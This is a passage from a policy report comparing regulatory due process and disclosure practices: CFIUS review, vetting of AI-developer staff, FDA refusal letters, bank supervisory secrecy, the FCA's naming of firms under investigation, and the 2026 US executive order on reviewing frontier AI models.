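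By statute, courts cannot review the President's decision to block a purchase. Ralls argued instead that the government had taken its property without due process of law. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). It held that judges could review the process without reviewing the President's judgment about the danger. Ralls had fully owned the companies under state law, and it did not forfeit its rights by failing to seek approval in advance. The government should have given Ralls the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the President decided, but it could still withhold the classified evidence.

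A lower court then ordered CFIUS to give Ralls its unclassified information and findings, let the company reply in writing, and send the President an updated recommendation (*Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*). In November 2014 Ralls received 3,487 pages (vLex, *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*). The government withheld parts of only two documents under executive privilege, which protects some internal deliberations. The number of pages suggests the government could have explained much of its concern to Ralls in 2012 without revealing a secret. The two sides settled in 2015.

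Most foreign buyers are in a weaker position than Ralls. They usually notify CFIUS before completing a purchase, as JD Supra noted, so they do not yet own the property that the court protected. Caesars failed in Massachusetts for a similar reason, since it only hoped to get a casino licence.

The distinction could matter if Congress required frontier AI developers to hold licences. A company that already sold its models and owned data centres when the law took effect could argue that refusing it a licence took away an existing business. A new company would have a much weaker claim. Congress could treat both alike by giving every applicant the unclassified evidence and a summary of the rest.

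### Vetting the staff of AI developers

Frontier AI developers employ many foreign researchers, and export law restricts what those researchers may see. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on June 30. In response, Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes vetting foreign staff instead of excluding them.

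The depth of the check would depend on what an employee can access. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, would face questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts abroad. The strictest checks would apply to the few who could disable a model's safeguards or copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For these employees, a developer could adapt the SEAD 4 guidelines and continue vetting after hiring.

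The developer would both investigate and decide, though the government might help. In June 2026 the President directed defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting staff as one option. Just Security suggests the government could keep sensitive counterintelligence information to itself and send the developer only a recommendation about access. The Commerce Department would still decide on export licences for employees who needed them.

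The proposal offers some protection to the people vetted. Nationality alone would not normally decide the outcome, and most staff would avoid an intrusive investigation. However, the government's policy is to refuse weapons technology licences for Chinese nationals, so a developer might have to keep them off some tests even if they passed the vetting.

California law also requires an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background to disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written consent and let the person request a copy of the report. A specialist in economic espionage told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that Congress could override such requirements for a narrow set of sensitive jobs, but does not propose a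 hearing or an appeal in their place.

An employee could then be in much the same position as Greene, or a worse one. Greene had two hearings and a list of charges, but this employee might hear only that access had been refused. The government would hold the evidence, and the developer would act on a recommendation it could not check. Suing would also be difficult. The government was clearly responsible in Greene's case because the Navy had ordered his company to exclude him, but a developer that followed a recommendation would have made the decision itself, and the Constitution's due process rules do not bind private employers. Yet few companies would keep an employee whom an intelligence agency had advised against. Since only a handful of companies do this work, a refusal that became known to the others could end a researcher's career in the field.

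The 1960 executive order is a model for fixing this. The government could give the employee a summary of its concerns, and an official who had not worked on the investigation could hear the employee's reply before the government sent its recommendation to the developer. This would be a small burden if the government advised against only a few people each year.

The proposal also would not vet most of the people who could betray a developer, because export law does not count U.S. citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. In early October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer who had allegedly hidden an audio recorder in an executive conference room. No court has yet tested the allegations. He was a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*, so vetting limited to foreign persons would not have covered him. If the aim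 is to stop theft and sabotage, it makes more sense to vet everyone who can copy a model's weights.

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the federal government should treat the security of AI companies as its own responsibility, not a private business decision. If the government took over decisions about access, rejected employees would at least have an agency to challenge. Under *Egan*, though, a court would probably still refuse to review whether the agency's decision was correct.

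## Drug approval in the United States: publishing the reasons for refusal

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. Because it judges a product, its work is closer to approving an AI model than to licensing a developer. For decades the FDA published its reasons when it approved a drug but kept them confidential when it refused, so companies could describe a refusal as they liked. In 2015 FDA researchers measured how much companies left out of those descriptions, and in 2025 the agency began publishing its refusal letters.

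### Reviewers, signatories and advisory committees

An application for a new drug contains trial results, details of how the company makes the drug, and a proposed label. A team at the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research examines it. Physicians weigh the benefits against the side effects, statisticians often rerun the company's analyses from the original data, and chemists and toxicologists study the substance. The reviewers write up their conclusions, and a more senior official signs the decision. For a drug with a new active ingredient, that official is usually the head of the office above the review division.

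The investigators and the decision-maker therefore work in one chain of command and can talk freely, but they sometimes disagree. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, the Center's director, decided to approve eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, against her reviewers' advice. Ellis Unger, a senior official who thought the evidence was too weak, appealed to the FDA's commissioner, who let her decision stand. The FDA published their memos with the approval. If Woodcock had refused the drug, most of that argument would have stayed confidential.

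For some applications, the FDA also consults an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts. The committee meets in public, questions the company and the FDA's reviewers, and usually votes. The FDA publishes its reviewers' assessment shortly before the meeting, so outsiders can read the agency's concerns while the application is still pending. These committees include a nonvoting industry representative. In April 2026, the FDA asked for legislation to remove industry from the committees, according to BioCentury's *FDA’s budget proposal include policy wish list* (2026).

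The FDA does not have to follow a committee's vote. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a committee had rejected the evidence for it almost unanimously. It also refuses drugs that committees support. Of 61 refused applications in the FDA researchers' study, 35 had gone to committees, which favoured approval in 18 cases, according to figures reprinted by the Pink Sheet (2015), a trade publication. Some of those 18 refusals may have rested on manufacturing problems, which committees seldom consider.

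### Complete response letters

When the FDA decides that it cannot approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter (CRL). The letter lists the deficiencies and may recommend ways to fix them, such as another clinical trial. The company can then resubmit, withdraw or ask for a formal hearing, which is rare. A refusal is often temporary, and 25 of the 61 applications in the study later won approval.

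FDA regulations bar the agency from revealing that an application exists unless the company has already made it public. The agency also treated its refusal letters as confidential commercial information. A rival that read one could learn how close the company was to selling a drug and which trial design the FDA would accept, without paying for the research. Once the FDA approved a drug, it generally published the earlier letters with the rest of the review file, so the letters it kept secret were mainly about drugs it had not approved.

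In 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing each letter when the agency sent it. The task force argued that companies might give an incomplete picture of the FDA's reasons, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Commissioner Makary Promises Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters* (2025). Industry objected, and the FDA did not act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, who became commissioner in 2017, had supported publication but decided against it. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by an advocate of publication, he later said the obstacle was the staff time needed for redaction, not industry's objections.

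### What companies left out

Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA could read the confidential letters, which outside researchers could not. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, they compared the letters with the companies' announcements. The study covered every application for which the Center first issued a complete response letter between August 11, 2008, when the FDA adopted this type of letter, and June 27, 2013. Of the 61 applications, 48 were for conventional drugs and 13 were for biologics, which are medicines derived from living organisms (Karst and Torrente, 2015, *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*). The researchers counted only the first letter about each application (Rapaport, 2015, *Public Rarely Knows Why FDA Rejects New Drugs*).

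Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) reported that the FDA researchers looked for companies' announcements on their websites, through search engines and in filings with the financial regulator. They then divided each FDA letter and company announcement into separate statements, sorted these into seven broad subjects and 64 narrower ones, and checked which of the FDA's statements the company had repeated. RAPS's *FDA researchers make case for more transparency* explained that a letter calling a drug unsafe, ineffective and badly manufactured would count as three statements.

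The companies announced nothing about 11 of the refusals (18 per cent). For another 13, they issued announcements that matched none of the FDA's statements.

| What the FDA wrote | In its letters | Matched by the company |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new safety or efficacy trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
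| Letters reporting more deaths among people given the drug | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Few of the refusals were about paperwork. Nearly half the letters raised problems with both safety and efficacy, and only 13 per cent raised neither. The FDA now often says that companies left out 85 per cent of its safety and efficacy concerns, a figure that combines the table's safety and efficacy rows.

The companies' statements were typically accurate, according to Managed Healthcare Executive, so they misled readers mainly by omission. In the Pink Sheet figures, companies disclosed at least one of the FDA's reasons for refusing 70 per cent of drugs that were the first of their kind, against 56 per cent of others. There were so few applications that this difference could easily be due to chance.

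The 14 per cent figure probably overstates how badly the companies informed people. The researchers gave every statement equal weight, and a letter contained about 11 on average, so a company that clearly explained only the two most serious problems would still have scored poorly. Judging whether two statements match is also subjective. The omissions about trials and deaths are harder to excuse. A new trial can take years, and 13 of the 32 companies told to run one did not mention it. The researchers also worked for an agency that had considered publishing the letters, and Karst and Torrente, who are industry lawyers, saw the study as part of a campaign to publish them.

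### Silence by other regulators

The study is good evidence that when a regulator says nothing, the company gives the public an incomplete account. Companies in other industries have the same reason to play down bad news. MGM, for example, wrote the first public summary of New Jersey's findings against its partner. But the exact percentages apply only to American drug companies in those five years and are no basis for predicting how an AI developer would describe a failed review.

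Companies may say even less about decisions that attract less attention. In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021), Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues examined letters in which the FDA declined to begin a review because the application was inadequate. The companies disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA had given. Privately owned companies might disclose still less because they have no stock market investors to inform.

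The 2015 study could not test whether publication would make companies more candid, because the FDA was keeping all the letters confidential when the companies wrote their announcements. The European Medicines Agency has to publish its reasons for refusing a drug, according to Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015), so researchers could compare what a company said about the same drug after a European refusal and after an American one.

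Canada's regulator, Health Canada, still discloses little. *New drug submissions in Canada*, which covered 272 new drugs from December 2015 to the end of 2022, identified 11 cases in which a company withdrew its submission after Health Canada found problems that would have prevented approval. Health Canada generally gave few or no details of these problems. The analysis did not examine whether the companies disclosed the missing details themselves.

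### The letters published in 2025

On July 10, 2025, the FDA published more than 200 letters about applications submitted between 2020 and 2024. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said drug developers had been playing a "guessing game". The agency argued that the letters could help other companies avoid repeating mistakes. But all the drugs in this batch had since won approval, and most of the letters were already public in the FDA's approval files (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*).

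The larger change came on September 4, when the FDA posted 89 letters issued since 2024 about pending or withdrawn applications. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, said the public had never before had access to such letters. The agency also promised to release new letters promptly after sending them. It would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and private personal information, but keep the companies' names.

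### Legal objections

The FDA cited Executive Order 14303, in which President Trump told agencies to release scientific information likely to affect important public policies or private decisions. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and the FDA's regulation still treated the existence of an undisclosed application as confidential. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said that publishing certain letters was "just not legal", according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026). While she was there, the agency decided against publication, partly for legal reasons. According to RAPS's *Expert: FDA’s real-time release of CRLs may violate law, hinder discussion with sponsors*, Eva Temkin, a former FDA lawyer, argued that the policy also violated the Administrative Procedure Act. That Act generally requires an agency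 to seek public comment before changing a binding regulation.

This objection does not apply to every letter. If a company has announced its application, the regulation no longer requires the FDA to hide the application's existence. The agency must still protect trade secrets in the letter, and companies have complained that it does not do this well enough. In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drugmaker, saying that the published letter to Immedica Pharma had given competitors a "roadmap" to approval.

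The petition asked the FDA to stop publishing the letters. It also asked that companies get advance notice and ten days to contest a release, according to BioSpace's *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump*. Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters* reported that Capricor Therapeutics had already complained that the agency published its letter without warning and misinterpreted its data. Ten days' notice seems reasonable. It would let a company point out a trade secret that the redactors had missed, or prepare a reply to publish beside the letter. But FDA staff would have to settle disputes over redaction, and the company could use the ten days to publish its own version first.

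### Pauses in 2026

The FDA stopped releasing letters in April 2026, after the petition, but did not confirm the pause until July. It posted 14 more letters on July 10 (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause*, 2026). Within days, a spokesperson confirmed that the pause was over and said the agency had been strengthening its process for redacting letters (Fierce Biotech, *FDA plans to release more drug rejection letters as controversial policy resumes*).

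The agency had also begun to seek a firmer legal basis for the policy. In April Makary asked Congress for explicit authority to disclose the letters' contents. The FDA planned to propose a rule in October that would expand the commissioner's discretion to release the letters, though RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* notes that agencies frequently miss such dates. The rule would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, but it might not settle how much of a letter's contents the FDA may publish.

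A disclosure policy that depends on a commissioner's enthusiasm is easy for the next commissioner to drop. Commissioner Makary left the FDA in May. On October 2 the agency restated its commitment to openness about refusals in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026). Six weeks later it appeared to have paused the disclosures again, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). At the start of December the FDA still had no permanent commissioner, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

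### Effects on what companies say

Investment analysts think companies have become more forthcoming. In February 2026 Disc Medicine published its own letter when it announced that the FDA had refused its drug for a rare disease, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, recalled an earlier company that kept saying it needed more clarity about what the FDA wanted. When she obtained the letter and the minutes of a meeting with the agency, she found that the FDA's position had been clear all along. A company that tried this now would risk being quickly contradicted. Redactions in the letters still leave room for interpretation, and meeting minutes remain private.

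Baral said she had not seen a formal quantitative analysis of the policy's effects. Analysts benefit from free information about the companies they follow, so they are not neutral judges of the policy. Researchers could repeat Lurie's comparison for refusals since September 2025, counting only what each company announced before the FDA posted its letter. Refusals during the pauses would be a weak comparison group, because a company might still have expected the FDA to publish its letter later.

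## Financial supervision: secret findings and the naming of firms under investigation

Unlike a drug company, which can describe an FDA refusal in its own words, an American bank may not publicly describe its examiners' findings. Federal law treats the findings as the government's property, even when the bank holds a copy. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, publishes the outcomes of its cases with reasons. In 2024 it proposed naming more firms while still investigating them, but it dropped the plan a year later.

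### Confidential supervisory information

Three federal agencies supervise most American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises its state-chartered member banks and the companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most other state banks.

What these agencies learn or conclude about a bank is called confidential supervisory information. According to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, the Federal Reserve's definition covers nonpublic information that it creates or obtains while supervising, investigating or disciplining a bank, and anything derived from that information. The Freedom of Information Act exempts this material, so the public cannot get it through a records request. The material includes examination reports,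 letters to the bank's directors and the bank's ratings. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash at short notice) and sensitivity to market risk.

Under section 261.20 of the Federal Reserve's rules, reprinted by CustomsMobile, a bank's own directors may not disclose confidential supervisory information without written permission from the Federal Reserve's General Counsel, unless an exception applies. A bank generally cannot reveal its rating to an insurer, a potential buyer or someone who is suing it, according to Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules*. A bank criticized by its examiners therefore cannot publish a summary of the criticisms, whether flattering or honest. It must still warn investors about serious risks to its business,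 but without revealing what the examiners think of them. CFIUS's confidentiality rule, by contrast, binds only the government.

Federal law requires the agencies to publish their final enforcement orders against banks. A settlement order stays confidential until both sides have signed it, according to the OCC's (2026) proposal to change its disclosure rules. But examiners raise many problems that never lead to a formal order.

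### Arguments for and against secrecy

The main argument for secrecy is the danger of a bank run. A bank lends out or invests most of the money its customers deposit, so even a sound bank can fail if too many of them withdraw it at once. If examiners published a poor rating, they could cause the failure they were trying to prevent. Few other businesses are this fragile, because most companies' creditors cannot all demand payment on the same day.

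The OCC also argues that supervision depends on candour, and that without secrecy bankers would hesitate to share bad news and examiners would soften their criticism for fear of its effects. Banks would still have to answer examiners' questions, but examiners cannot ask about a problem they do not suspect, and they learn more from managers who volunteer information.

The argument against secrecy is that it hides the supervisors' mistakes along with the bank's. If examiners find a serious problem and then fail to insist on a remedy, only they and the bank know, and neither has much reason to complain. The OCC now accepts part of this criticism, saying that its current rules limit the public's access to information needed to understand how it supervises banks.

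### Applying for a bank charter

A national bank needs a charter from the OCC, which investigates the applicant and decides whether to grant it. Representative Jayapal modelled her proposed charters for AI companies on this kind of licence. The OCC's licensing rules (12 CFR part 5) split the application into a public file and a confidential one.

An applicant normally has to publish a notice of its plans, and anyone can comment within 30 days. The public file contains the application, its supporting documents and the comments, except for material the OCC treats as confidential. An applicant that wants material kept confidential has to ask, and should limit the request to specific passages. Applicants commonly make these requests for their detailed business plans, financial projections and organisers' personal finances. If the OCC disagrees with a request, it can put the passages in the public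 file after notifying the applicant. It can also withhold material on its own initiative.

A member of the public can therefore object that a proposed director cheated customers at another bank, but may be unable to challenge the new bank's profit forecasts. The public file also includes submissions from the applicant and commenters but not the OCC staff's conclusions about them. The OCC's 2026 proposal lists licensing records among its examples of confidential supervisory information. The OCC publishes its charter decisions, including the conditions it imposes, so outsiders can see what it required of a new bank but not its full assessment.

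### Silicon Valley Bank

On March 10, 2023, California's financial regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors. Its customers had tried to withdraw $42 billion the day before. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money before others did.

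Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) released a review of its own supervision, along with more than two dozen confidential documents about the bank. In its *Preface* (2023), the Federal Reserve said that releasing this material was in the public interest because the events were exceptional. Staff who had not directly supervised the bank wrote the review and had full access to the records.

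The public learned that when the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved findings on its safety and soundness, three times the average for similar banks. Twelve were "matters requiring immediate attention", the more serious of the two grades. The table groups the findings in the Federal Reserve's list, which leaves out four consumer issues.

| Subject | Open findings | Requiring immediate attention | Oldest finding |
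|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and controls | 20 | 10 | June 2019 |
| Liquidity | 6 | 2 | November 2021 |
| Capital | 3 | 0 | August 2021 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | 0 | June 2022 |

The examiners had noticed some of the weaknesses that destroyed the bank. In November 2021 they criticised its tests of how it would cope with losing deposits and its plan for raising cash in an emergency. In May 2022 they issued findings against its board, internal auditors and risk management. But they did not issue their finding on how the bank modelled interest rates until November 2022, less than four months before it failed. About half of the 31 findings concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers, so the examiners saw the danger less clearly than a reader might infer from the total.

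The documents revealed more about the supervisors. In 2021 the supervisors told Silicon Valley Bank to expect a memorandum of understanding (an agreement to fix specified problems) about its information technology. They dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. No written policy required this, and the reviewers found it hard to judge how much the pressure had affected Silicon Valley Bank.

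The Federal Reserve Board also grades the regional Reserve Banks on their supervision. From 2019 to 2022 it rated the San Francisco Reserve Bank's work on regional and large banks "Strong" or "Effective" every year. In 2022 its staff praised the "superior ability" of the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank. These grades were internal, so nobody outside could question their basis. In the letter introducing its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) conceded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) later found that supervisors had not adapted their approach as the bank's risks changed.

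### Whether earlier publication would have helped

If the Federal Reserve had published the liquidity findings in November 2021, some customers would probably have moved their uninsured money elsewhere. Interest rates were still very low and the bank's bonds had lost little value, so the bank might have survived the withdrawals. Its managers would also have had a stronger reason to fix the problems. Publishing the same findings in late 2022 could have started the run a few months early.

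Secrecy only partly explains why the public was unaware of the bank's problems. Its published accounts already showed large losses on its bonds, but most customers did not react until March 2023. An official warning might have attracted more attention than a figure in the accounts, though nobody can be sure.

Publishing the Board's grades for the San Francisco Reserve Bank would have carried much less risk of a run, because the grades did not identify any individual bank as weak. The high grades would have misled readers in this case, but journalists and legislators could at least have asked why a supervisor with such grades left so many problems open.

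After a bank has failed, disclosure can no longer cause a run, and federal law requires an inspector general's review if the loss to the deposit insurance fund is large enough. These reviews give the public a detailed account of supervision in the worst cases. Similar files on banks that recovered remain closed, so outsiders cannot tell whether examiners treated those banks differently or the banks were luckier.

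### Changes to American bank supervision in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Federal Reserve changed its rating system so that more large banks could count as well managed. Its supervisors have also closed or downgraded a number of findings to fit a new statement of supervisory principles, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. Some of those findings may have been trivial, but the public cannot check because findings against individual banks are confidential.

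In 2026 the FDIC and the OCC each proposed looser rules on confidential information, with comments due by October 5, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). Both proposals would let a bank share its examiners' findings without first asking permission, under certain conditions. According to Mondaq's *OCC Follows FDIC In Proposing More Practical Rules*, the OCC's version would allow sharing with six groups, including companies that own or serve the bank, candidates for senior jobs and potential merger partners. The bank could share the findings with no more than three potential merger partners, and each would have to sign a confidentiality agreement.

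These changes would mainly help banks and the companies they deal with. A buyer could learn about a bank's weaknesses before agreeing to a merger, but depositors would learn nothing new. The OCC's proposal would do more for historians, because the agency would release records at least 25 years old on request unless an exemption applied and there was also good cause to withhold them. The OCC argues that by then most of the people involved will have left and the criticisms will no longer apply. Researchers could then study how supervisors behaved, but far too late for anyone to hold those supervisors to account. The OCC has asked whether a different period would be better.

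The Federal Reserve last updated its own rules in 2020. Its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, argued in January 2026 that broad secrecy can prevent banks from sharing information that would make them safer, according to Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* (2026). Senator Bill Hagerty has urged the agencies to let banks disclose findings in confidence to members of Congress. That would let someone outside the agencies notice weak supervision without alarming depositors, but only if a bank chose to tell them.

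In July 2026 the three agencies also agreed to limit how much highly sensitive information they collect. Examiners may now inspect diagrams of a bank's computer networks on its premises, or through its own systems, instead of taking copies. The agencies said they wanted to reduce the cybersecurity risks of collecting and storing such material. They did not name an incident that prompted the change, but Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information* (2026) points to a breach of the OCC's email system, disclosed in April 2025, which exposed information about banks' finances. Keeping fewer copies protects against theft in a way that a legal ban on disclosure does not, but it may leave a later reviewer unable to see what the examiners saw.

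### Who decides at the FCA

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) both investigates firms and decides what to do about them, but the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 limits how it combines these roles. Under section 395 of the Act, *The FCA's and PRA's procedures* (2025), most formal decisions must be made by someone who was not directly involved in establishing the evidence, or by a group of at least two people that includes such a person. The section also covers the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the finances of banks and insurers.

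An investigator may therefore help decide a case, but not alone. The American rule on separation of functions would exclude the investigator entirely. The British minimum is fairly weak, because the Act does not stop investigators in a group from outvoting its one independent member.

The FCA can make an exception for supervisory notices, which it uses, for example, to stop a firm from taking new customers. A sufficiently senior official can issue one without meeting the usual test if the FCA considers this necessary to advance its objectives. The FCA must publish its procedures and follow them. If it breaks them, its decision remains valid, but the tribunal that hears appeals can take the breach into account.

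The FCA goes beyond the legal minimum in contested disciplinary cases by giving the decision to its Regulatory Decisions Committee, most of whose members come from outside the FCA's staff. The committee has its own legal advisers and reports to the FCA's board, not to the managers who run investigations. The investigators recommend a penalty, and the committee decides whether to send the firm a warning notice. The firm can then see the evidence and reply in writing or in person before the committee decides the case. A firm that disagrees with the decision can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, a court that considers the evidence afresh. If a firm settles, senior FCA staff approve the outcome instead of the committee.

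In November 2021 the FCA transferred a large part of the committee's work to senior staff, who now decide whether to refuse a firm's application for a licence, cancel its permission to operate or impose many kinds of restriction. The FCA wanted to act faster against firms that were harming customers. Lawyers and industry groups objected that it was removing an independent check from decisions that can close a business. Section 395 still applies to these decisions, and firms can still go to the tribunal, but a small firm may run out of money before the tribunal rules.

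New Jersey's 2011 casino reform kept a second body, separate from the investigators, to decide first licences. The FCA took first-licence decisions away from its committee but left it to decide contested penalties. That makes sense if most refused applicants are plainly unqualified, but it gives a new firm less independent review than an established firm facing a fine.

### When the FCA may publish a notice

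Section 391 of the 2000 Act sets out what the FCA may publish at each stage of a case.

| Notice | Stage of the case | Publication by the FCA |
|---|---|---|
| Warning notice | The FCA proposes to act, and the firm can reply | In disciplinary cases, the FCA may publish information about the matter after consulting the firm, but not the notice itself |
| Decision notice | The FCA has decided, and the firm can go to the tribunal | The FCA must publish the information it considers appropriate |
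| Final notice | The case is over and the FCA is taking action | The FCA must publish the information it considers appropriate |
| Supervisory notice | The FCA is changing or restricting what a firm may do | The FCA must publish the information it considers appropriate once the notice takes effect |

The FCA may not publish if it thinks publication would be unfair to the person concerned, harm consumers or endanger financial stability. The firm may not publish a warning notice. Section 395 also bars the person who proposed publicity at the warning stage from taking part in the decision to approve it.

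Under these rules, the public can read the FCA's reasons while an appeal may still be pending. The rules do not cover the investigation, which can last years before the first notice.

### The proposal to name firms under investigation

The FCA does not normally say whether it is investigating a firm, but its policy has long allowed it to do so in exceptional circumstances. In February 2024 it proposed replacing this test with a broader one, under which it would name a firm whenever it judged that to be in the public interest. It argued that earlier publicity would deter misconduct, encourage witnesses to come forward and show the public what it was doing.

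The FCA would have given a firm one business day's notice before naming it. After almost the whole industry objected, it revised the plan in November 2024, raising the notice to ten days and adding the effect on the firm to the test, according to CMS's *Regulator retreat*. Business groups still objected that the policy could damage the sector when the burden of regulation was already growing, Insurance Times (2025) reported.

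Lord Forsyth, who chaired a House of Lords committee on financial regulation, made the most specific objection. Clyde & Co (2025) quotes him as saying that investigations took three to four years on average and that 56 per cent ended without further action. He warned that the FCA could therefore unfairly damage the reputations of half the firms it investigated.

This overstates the likely harm, because the FCA proposed to name only firms whose cases met the public-interest test, and those cases might have ended in action more often than the rest. An investigation that ends without action also does not prove the firm innocent. But customers and lenders might leave a named firm long before anyone knew the result. Long investigations also support the FCA's proposal, since customers may keep dealing with a dishonest firm for three or four years without knowing that the regulator suspects it.

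On March 11, 2025, the FCA told a parliamentary committee that it was dropping the public-interest test, citing a lack of consensus. Lord Forsyth called the FCA's consultation "an abject failure", according to Pinsent Masons. The episode shows how strongly firms resist publicity before a finding, but not whether naming them would have deterred misconduct, because the FCA never tried the policy.

### The policy since June 2025

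The FCA kept the exceptional circumstances test and made three less controversial changes (Clifford Chance, *FCA drops name and shame proposals for regulated firms*, 2025). It can confirm an investigation that the firm or another authority has already announced, warn the public about firms that may be doing regulated business without permission, and publish more detail about the problems it is investigating without naming the firm.

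The FCA's power to confirm an investigation addresses part of the problem in the MGM case, where the company wrote the first public account of the findings against it. According to HSF Kramer (2025), the FCA previously could not generally confirm or deny an investigation that someone else had revealed. It can now correct a false impression that it is not investigating, but it must still protect confidential information that firms give it, so it may be unable to correct a misleading account of the evidence.

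The first court challenge to the policy came from The Claims Protection Agency, a company that helped people claim compensation over car loans. The FCA was investigating whether its advertisements exaggerated what customers might receive and failed to explain that they could claim themselves for free. It was also looking into high-pressure selling and the treatment of vulnerable customers, according to Burness Paull's *Financial Conduct Authority fends off challenge to decision to name firm*. The FCA gave the company 24 hours' notice that it would announce the investigation. The company sued, arguing that the FCA had misread its own test and acted unreasonably.

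The FCA agreed not to name the company until the court had ruled. The court kept the company anonymous during the case because naming it would have settled the dispute. CMS's *High Court dismisses judicial review of the FCA’s decision to name firm* (2025) reports that on October 23, 2025, the High Court ruled that the FCA's decision to name the company was lawful and reasonable. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, and the FCA named the company in early January 2026.

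The FCA said it had not concluded that the company broke any rules, but that customers could now consider their options, according to Legal Futures' *FCA goes public with claims company investigation after court battle*. The company had used 38 trading names. A warning that did not name it would have helped customers much less, because they could not have known whether the warning concerned their own claims company. Naming a firm is easier to justify when customers can avoid a loss by acting at once, as they could here by making their own claims for free.

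The FCA has promised to report each year how many of its publicised investigations end without action, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA releases recast Enforcement Guide* (2025). These figures will help to test Lord Forsyth's warning, but they may be too small to prove much as long as the FCA names firms only in exceptional circumstances.

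## Government reviews of frontier AI models in 2026

Neither the United States nor the European Union licenses frontier AI developers, but both now have procedures for examining their models. The American procedure is voluntary, and the government keeps most of its rules secret. The European one is compulsory and has public rules, though the European Commission could not enforce them against developers until August 2, 2026. The most drastic government action of the year was an American export restriction, imposed outside both procedures, that led Anthropic to shut down two models for 19 days.

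### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models". It doesn't define the term but directs agencies to identify these models by their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not clearly be covered.

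Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of these capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

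The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for the tests. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, makes the final decision after consulting other officials. Read strictly, the order has the director decide where to set the threshold. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, takes the director's authority to include deciding which models are covered, which would mean the same official sets the standard and applies it.

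A developer has no right to know why the NSA considers its model covered, because agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. Even if it did, a judge might find nothing to review, since the NSA's decision leads only to a request for access, which the developer may refuse. Section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval, so the decision cannot by itself stop a release.

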